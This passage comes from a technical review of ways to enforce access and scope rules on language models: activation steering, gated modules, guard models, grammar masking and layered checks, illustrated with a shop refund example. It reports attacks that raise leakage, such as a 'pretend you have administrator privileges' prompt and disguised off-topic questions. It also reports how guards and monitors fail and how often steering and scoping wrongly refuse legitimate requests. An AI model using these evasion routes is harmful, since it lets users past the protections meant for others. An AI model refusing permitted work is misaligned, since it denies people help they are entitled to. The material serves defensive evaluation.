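The main tests apply this only at the twentieth layer, with $\alpha = 0.5$. A second version, PERMIT-Gate, replaces the transformation with 32 multipliers between 0 and 1, which can only weaken a direction.

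For training, Sun and colleagues extended a collection of about 16,000 hospital documents for four roles, such as doctors and accountants. They defined four permission levels per role and assembled about 3,000 questions for each level, with answers that contain only what the level allows. Training adjusts $R$, $W_k$ and $b_k$ to make the model's answers match these. All levels share $R$, so each additional level adds only 32² + 32 = 1,056 parameters. One run took about two hours on a single GPU. The test records did not appear in the training data.

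They compared PERMIT with a model given no permission rules, a model given the rules in its system message, and ControlNet, an earlier steering method that pushes the model towards refusals or harmless answers. F1 measures how accurately an answer gives the permitted facts, and leakage is the share of answers that contain a forbidden fact.

| Method | F1, Llama 3.1 8B | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | F1, Qwen2.5 7B | Leakage, Qwen2.5 7B |
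|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 85.3 | 96.8% | 77.3 | 97.0% |
| Rules in the system message | 83.2 | 9.0% | 53.8 | 42.2% |
| ControlNet | 61.6 | 1.0% | 61.7 | 17.7% |
| PERMIT | 82.8 | 0.0% | 80.4 | 2.5% |
| PERMIT-Gate | 81.9 | 0.1% | 71.1 | 11.0% |

The paper's headline gain of more than 18 points in F1 is over ControlNet. On Llama, PERMIT leaks less than a model that reads written rules, but its answers are no more useful. On Qwen, which handled the written rules badly, PERMIT both reduced leakage and gave more useful answers. It took between 0.01 and 0.14 seconds longer per answer than written rules.

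Sun and colleagues also tried prompts such as "Pretend you have administrator privileges" on Llama. Leakage rose to 14.0% with written rules and 7.8% with ControlNet, but only to 1.0% with PERMIT. PERMIT's smaller increase makes sense because nothing a user types can change which matrix the application loads. However, they did not test attackers who adapt to the method, and they offer no formal guarantee. They recommend using PERMIT in addition to existing access controls.

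The measured leakage of zero may understate disclosure, because the test detects only exact matches with forbidden fields. It would not count "in her mid-thirties" as disclosing an age of 35. The result also depends on the strength of the intervention, since a weaker one allowed more leakage and a much stronger one suppressed permitted facts.

The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, a short program that deletes the forbidden fields before the model sees the record. Sun and colleagues argue that such filters miss information when retrieval goes wrong or when the model infers a hidden fact from the visible ones. That is a reason to use PERMIT on free text, where nobody has labelled the sensitive parts, but the tests with hospital records don't show how well it would work on such text.

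### Gradient routing and verified users

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, addresses questions whose risk depends on who asks, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An attacker could split a plan to modify a virus into many such questions. Wybitul proposes to recognise the subject inside the model and release the answer only to verified users:

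1. The developer adds a small module to the network for each risky subject, with a gate that turns it on.
2. During training, texts on virology update only the virology module, a technique called gradient routing. The gate learns to open for such texts.
3. When a conversation needs virology, the gate opens and software outside the model notices.
4. The software checks the user's credentials, such as membership of a research institution, and stops the answer if they are missing.

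The argument for this design is that an external guard is often less capable than the model it checks and may miss content that the model can interpret. A module inside the model would not have this disadvantage. But the design depends on the gate opening whenever the model uses the restricted knowledge. If the rest of the network has learned some virology, the model could answer with the gate shut. Wybitul did not build or test the design.

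Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built the modules. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a model and trains each on one subject. The shared part of the network learns from these texts only some of the time. There is no learned gate. Whoever deploys the model decides which modules to switch on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

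$E_1$ is the shared part, which is always on, and each $m_i$ for the other modules is 1 or 0. Four of these other modules give 16 possible combinations from one training run.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with the most thorough alternative, training a separate model for each combination of subjects without the unwanted texts. They scored each model by how much ordinary training it would take to predict a subject equally well, where 1 means as good as ordinary training on everything. On a test with children's stories, the retained subjects scored 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with separate models. One switched-off subject scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with separate models. These last two scores are well above zero because general knowledge of language helps with any story.

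GRAM again performed almost as well as separate models, with a fifth of the training compute, in a test with an 800-million-parameter model and real texts on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Brief fine-tuning restored little of the missing knowledge, but it largely reversed a method that removes knowledge after training. When only half of the texts had labels, the score on switched-off subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtered data. The score with filtered data was higher because the filter missed unlabelled texts on risky subjects. Larger models, up to 5 billion parameters, separated the subjects more clearly.

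These models only predict text. Roland and colleagues did not test what happens when a developer trains them to follow instructions, and they measured how well the models predict text instead of how well they perform dangerous tasks. They also acknowledge that some harmful knowledge may overlap too much with useful knowledge to separate.

*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) adds a check on each request. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which a learned router sends each token to a few of many modules. A fixed mask hides the private modules from the router unless the request is authenticated. The paper cites attacks on routers as a reason not to treat a learned router as a security boundary. These attacks are also a reason not to rely on Wybitul's learned gate. Neither this system nor GRAM uses a learned gate to trigger a credential check, so that part of Wybitul's proposal remains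 untested.

### Side effects and false triggers

General knowledge tests can miss the damage that steering does. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected 400 harmful requests that open models had answered, 50 for each of eight models. For each request they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours, five with the same structure and five with the same key words. If the request was about how to silence a pistol, a neighbour might be a question about the law on silencers.

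The table shows test results on Llama 3.1 8B for CAST, unconditional steering and two other selective methods. AdaSteer varies the steering strength according to how harmful a prompt seems, and *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns an adjustment meant to leave harmless prompts unchanged. The last column gives results on MMLU, a standard knowledge test.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU |
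|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| Unconditional steering | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

CAST lost only 0.07 points on MMLU but 26.3 points on the harmless neighbours. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that it had no side effects. Canesse and colleagues chose the neighbours to be difficult, so ordinary users would see fewer wrong refusals than this. The results vary by model. On Qwen2.5 3B, AlphaSteer still answered 94.2% of the neighbours but lost almost five points on MMLU.

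A condition can also be triggered by harmless requests. When Kwon and colleagues calibrated CAST for the same Llama model, its threshold separated harmful prompts from ordinary instructions, but it also classed many mathematics questions as harmful. The model's score on GSM8K problems dropped from 74.6% to 0.4%. The two teams calibrated CAST separately and used different tests, which probably explains why the other team found almost no damage to the model's general abilities.

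AltSteer's own trigger compares the prompt with the refusal direction and averages the result over all layers. It left the mathematics score at 74.3%. On Llama, 96% of the prompts that activated it were harmful, but it missed almost a quarter of all harmful prompts. A single-layer version activated on nearly every prompt to Qwen2.5. Developers therefore need to calibrate and test a trigger on the requests their application receives, which for the shop would include angry complaints and questions about knives.

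### Access to the model's internals

A shop that uses a closed model through an API cannot read or change its hidden states, so only the provider could offer these methods. With an open-weight model, the shop can add them itself. Steering requires hooks, code that intervenes between layers on every request, but Kasliwal and colleagues' edited models don't need them. The vectors and edits are specific to one model, so a new version needs new ones. Most of the steering tests used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how selective the methods would be in the largest current models.

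Hooks don't protect a model that anyone can download, because whoever runs it can leave them out. A weight edit stays in the downloaded file, although further training may undo it. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the modules for dangerous subjects before releasing a model, so that nobody can switch them back on.

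## Testing and comparing the approaches

A mask may produce valid JSON every time, while a guard catches 90% of harmful answers. A developer can't choose between them by comparing the two percentages, which come from different tests. A fair comparison runs every mechanism on the same requests and measures five things:

- how often a forbidden output gets through, such as Ana receiving Ben's refund
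- how often the system blocks something the rule permits, such as Ben's own refund
- how good the permitted answers are
- how much delay the mechanism adds, including in the slowest cases
- how the first two rates change when an attacker studies the system and keeps trying

Testing only whether a model refuses harmful requests can make a bad system look excellent. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse harmful political requests. In the strongest version, unsafe behaviour on wider safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But that version had mostly learned to refuse, rejecting 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for over-refusal, up from 2%. A second experiment used 1,539 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subject. Training on such borderline cases cut wrong refusals from 32.9% to 4.2%, but correct refusals also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.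 Whether that is a good trade depends on the subject, and judging it requires both figures.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) reports three of the measures for a guard against data leaks through coding agents. On 927 prompts, the guard caught 96.5% of violations and raised false alarms on 3.0% of permitted prompts. The median check took 0.67 seconds, but one in twenty took 2.4 seconds or more, long enough for users to notice. Test results also depend on how the policy is written, since the same model caught only 60.1% of violations when it received a one-line policy instead of the full text.

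Tests that use fixed attacks usually understate the risk from a determined attacker, as the IH-Challenge experiments showed. A reported attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed and what the attacker could observe, unless the rate follows from the design, as the zero rates for type-directed privilege separation do.

### The same item under two rules

Ordinary test sets give each item one correct label, so a guard can do well on them by learning what usually counts as harmful, without using the policy. Testers have to keep the item the same and change the policy to find out whether the guard follows it.

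Suppose a test has 100 photographs, and the guard judges each one twice, once under a policy that allows it and once under a policy that blocks it. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it is right exactly once per photograph.

| Guard | Single answers right | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 50% | 0% |
| Judges the photograph and ignores the policy | 50% | 0% |
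| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Reads the policy, with independent errors 10% of the time | 90% | 81% |

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind for images, with 2,000 questions about 265 images. Nearly every image appears both with policies that allow it and with policies that block it. For example, a social media policy blocks a photograph of a bank card and allows a selfie, while a policy for a bank's identity check does the reverse.

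Their Policy Shift Score groups the questions by image and type of risk. Within each group $g$, it takes every pair of questions with opposite correct answers, called flip pairs, and gives credit only if the model answers both correctly:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\text{flip pairs in } g \text{ with both answers right}}{\text{all flip pairs in } g}$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups with at least one flip pair. If an image comes with one permissive policy and two strict ones, its group has two flip pairs. A model that gets the permissive policy and only one of the strict policies right scores 0.5 for that group. Averaging over groups stops an image with many policies from dominating the result.

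| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 | 0.23 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guard | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 | 2.08 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.07 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 s |

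GuardReasoner has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never gets both halves of a pair right. F1 is misleading here because a guard that blocks everything scores about 67 on a test where half the items are violations. Random guessing gives a Policy Shift Score of 25, and a score far below that suggests that a model is reacting to the image and not to the rule.

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard-7B from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 4.8 on flip pairs. They used matched pairs and an extra term that penalises the model unless it rates an image as clearly less acceptable under the strict policy than under the permissive one. Without this term, the average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. The model's accuracy was 86.3% on the policy families used in training but 69.9% on new ones, where people scored 90%.

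Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tried something similar with text. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and checked whether the guard's verdict changed to "safe". The verdict changed for 64% of the samples with Qwen3-4B, 82% when that model reasoned first, and only 36% with DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically to read policies. Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%. A guard that accepts written policies still seems to judge some content by habits learned in training. However, the test scores only the verdict after the rule is deleted, so a guard that called everything safe would always pass. Qwen3-4B was poor at finding violations in the first place, with an F1 of just 26.9 on the complete policy.

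For the shop, each pair of tests uses the same request, "Please refund order 1182", but changes the login. The system passes only if Ben gets the refund and Ana doesn't. A developer can generate hundreds of such pairs from the order database and use the payment program's own rule to determine the correct answers.

### Training compared with a grammar

Few studies test two of the mechanisms on the same task, but *STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026) did so for training and masking. Qwen3-4B had to read a report and fill in a JSON object according to a schema that came with the request. The reports and the correct objects came from the same spreadsheets, so a program could check the values. Ahn and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 18,560 such examples, then tested the original and the trained copy on 851 others, with and without masking by the XGrammar engine.

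| Model | Decoding | Exact match | Fits the schema | Values correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Free | 38.4% | 92.1% | 69.1% |
| Untrained | XGrammar | 34.3% | 95.2% | 66.9% |
| Trained | Free | 74.3% | 98.2% | 90.7% |
| Trained | XGrammar | 74.5% | 94.1% | 88.5% |

Training raised exact matches by 36 points and correct values by 22. Adding the grammar to the trained model left exact matches about the same and made the other two measures slightly worse. The grammar also increased the untrained model's median response time by about 9% and cut throughput by 15%.

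With an exact mask, every finished object would fit the schema, so the 95.2% and 94.1% point to gaps in XGrammar's support for JSON Schema, outputs that hit the length limit, or both. These results are not evidence that masking harms a well-trained model. XGrammar could not compile 53 of the 851 schemas. The untrained rows exclude these schemas and the trained rows include them, which may explain part of the drop in the last row. The experiment compares training with one engine's performance on these schemas, which is still useful to a developer considering that engine.

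The trained model also had an advantage because the same process produced its training examples and the test. On 194 real documents from another benchmark, training raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from 78.0% to 84.9% but lowered the share of correct values from 39.1% to 34.5%. The choice of training data also matters. When Ahn and colleagues trained the same model on a public set of function calls, its schema validity on their test fell by 48 points.

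### Checking the output and trying again

Even the trained model broke the schema in 1.8% of cases, so an application that needs valid objects still has to check them. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick asked in *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (2025) whether checking alone might be enough. In their method, the model writes freely and a validator tests the finished object. If it fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. On the 9,558 schemas of JSONSchemaBench, this loop covered 95%, while popular masking engines covered as little as 50%. The loop typically added one to three seconds per schema.

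*Good-Enough Structured Generation* gives several reasons for the gap. Many real schemas contain conditions that no context-free grammar can express, and engines also handle poorly both tokens that straddle grammar symbols and grammars that need too many states. A validator avoids these problems because it only checks complete objects. The paper acknowledges that JSON may be an unusually favourable case, since models have seen so much of it. Engines have improved since 2025, so the gap is probably smaller now.

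Checking can restrict output as strictly as masking, provided the application releases nothing the validator rejects. In the remaining 5% of cases, the user gets no answer instead of an invalid one. The method suits a refund call, which has no effect until the payment program accepts it, but not a streamed reply.

Retrying after a guard flags an output is only safe if the guard's check is exact. Suppose a model breaks the policy on every attempt and the guard misses 10% of violations, independently each time. If the model gets up to five attempts, the chance that a violation gets through is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. With no limit on attempts, the loop continues until the guard misses one. Limiting the number of attempts, or returning a fixed refusal after the first flag, reduces this risk.

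### Keeping a model to its subject

Several groups have compared ways to make a general model stick to one job, such as answering questions about a bank's services. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call this scoping. The model must refuse irrelevant requests while still answering relevant ones well. They compared six methods:

- a system prompt that names the permitted tasks
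- fine-tuning on correct answers to relevant requests and "I cannot answer that." for the rest
- preference training, where the model learns which of two replies is better
- a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states and decides whether to answer
- circuit breakers, a kind of training that pushes the hidden states for irrelevant requests far from their usual values, so that the output breaks down
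- fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers

The table gives results for Mistral-7B in two settings. One permitted language tasks, such as summarising and classifying text, and the other permitted mathematics and working out what programs do. "New" requests are of kinds that did not appear in the training data.

| Method | Relevant refused, language | New irrelevant refused, language | Relevant refused, maths and programs | New irrelevant refused, maths and programs |
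|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |

Every method except the system prompt refused at least 95% of irrelevant requests of the kinds covered in training. Fine-tuning would have looked almost perfect in a test limited to those kinds, but it answered about half or more of the irrelevant requests of new kinds. It improved as the training examples became more varied. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe, because circuit breakers are difficult to tune. A model with circuit breakers may also refuse by repeating the same few words, which an application would have to replace before a customer saw them.

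The extended version, *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), adds attacks by users who can edit only their own message. No method came close to stopping them all. The system prompt and fine-tuning did poorly, and circuit breakers did better. The probe did well against the attacks but refused too many legitimate requests.

Delcourt, Baek and colleagues ran a smaller comparison for an article on the forum LessWrong, with science and engineering questions as the permitted subject. A probe reduced Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on humanities questions from 67.0% to 0.6% by blocking nearly all of them. Accuracy on the permitted questions fell from 50.7% to 43.5%. An instruction to reject other subjects lowered the humanities score only to 51.5%. With the 1B model, the probe reduced accuracy on permitted questions much further, from 38.2% to 20.1%. Yunis and colleagues also found that probes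 work badly on very small models.

Larger models follow a system prompt better, but many still answer off-topic questions that are reworded to look relevant. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to set up 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. They asked each one relevant questions, plain exam questions on other subjects, and the same exam questions reworded to look relevant. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for relevant questions and the average of the two refusal rates, so an assistant that refused everything would score zero. Qwen3 235B accepted 99.1% of the relevant questions and refused 99.3% of the plain exam questions but only 28.7% of the reworded ones. Its refusal rates average 64.0%, which gives a combined score of 77.8%.

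| Model | Relevant accepted | Plain irrelevant refused | Disguised irrelevant refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9% |

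All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best already did well. Llama 3.3's combined score rose to 95.0% when a sentence added after the user's message told the model to refer back to its system prompt. The same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of relevant questions, up from 3%, and lowered its score. Lei and colleagues tried activation steering on three smaller models and two assistants, and it raised the score by 3 to 17 points.

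Getting a model to answer one irrelevant question can make it more likely to answer others. After Llama 3.3, acting as a personnel assistant, answered one disguised irrelevant question, its refusal rate for plain irrelevant questions dropped from 99.6% to 53.0%, an effect that single-message tests don't measure.

Most scope checks judge the request or the finished reply. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) points out that none of the earlier methods it reviews labels the subject of a response during generation. A reply that begins by discussing a parcel and moves on to legal advice may therefore reach the customer before any of these checks flags it.

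### Each mechanism in the shop

The table compares what each mechanism could contribute to enforcing the shop's rule.

| Mechanism | Guarantee | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grammar for tool calls | Every completed call has the right form, if the engine enforces the whole grammar | Token probabilities, or a provider's structured-output setting | Usually well under a millisecond per token | Ana gets a well-formed refund of Ben's order |
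| Grammar rebuilt after each order lookup | The call contains only an order number from the lookup | The same, plus a trustworthy lookup | A new grammar for each customer, often about 10 milliseconds | The model picks the wrong one of Ben's two orders |
| Permission check on each call | No refund runs unless the coded rule holds | The refund program; any model will do | A database query | The assistant promises a refund that the check then blocks |
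| Typed channel for untrusted text | An attacker's words never reach the model that acts | The application's design | A second model call and some lost detail | A false "arrived damaged" |
| Guard model on replies | None | The reply text, the policy and the order record | Tens of milliseconds or more per check | It misses an unusually worded promise, or blocks a good reply |
| Training to follow the developer's rules | None | A provider that has done the training, or the model's weights | Training data and computing time, but little per request | A persistent customer talks the model round |
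| Activation steering | None | The model's hidden states | Calibration for each model, then a short delay | It refuses an angry but legitimate complaint |

Of the approaches in the table, only the permission check can enforce both the login rule and the ownership rule on refunds, and it works with a closed model. The wording of the replies still depends on the mechanisms that offer no guarantees.

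### How much a second layer adds

Developers combine mechanisms in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a model breaks the rule on 2% of attempts, and a guard catches 90% of violations in a separate test. If the failures are independent, $0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002$, so 0.2% of attempts succeed. In general, the second factor has to be the guard's miss rate on the violations this particular model commits:

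$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{guard fails} \mid \text{model fails})$$

A disguised request may well be hard for both the model and the guard. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 attempts to get a forbidden refund, 1,000 are cleverly disguised. To measure the guard's miss rates, testers show it a violating reply to each attempt.

| Attempts | Model fails | Guard misses | Both fail |
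|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 plain | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 1,000 disguised | 180 | 55% | 99 |
| 10,000 in all | 200 (2%) | 10% | 100 (1%) |

The model fails 2% of the time and the guard misses 10% of attempts overall, but 1% of attempts get past both, five times the 0.2% expected if their failures were independent. An attacker who sends only disguised requests succeeds almost 10% of the time.

In the IH-Challenge tests, adding a second copy of the retrained GPT-5-Mini to check each answer reduced the paid attackers' success rate by only about 40%. A copy of the same model probably shares many of its weaknesses, and the attackers could adapt to the pair. The shop's payment program, by contrast, compares a login with a database record and never reads the customer's message, so a message that gets past both the model and the guard doesn't help the attacker pass that check.

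Wrong refusals also build up when layers are combined. If three layers each block 3% of legitimate requests independently, together they block $1 - 0.97^3$, or 8.7%, of them. In the scoping tests on mathematics and programs, the model refused none of the relevant requests after fine-tuning and 16% with circuit breakers, but 26% when both were applied in succession.

A developer should run the complete system on the same attempts and count the outcomes, instead of multiplying rates from separate tests. Low success rates take many attempts to confirm. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of attempts succeed, a tester needs about 1,500 independent attempts with no successes, and the result applies only to attacks like those tested.
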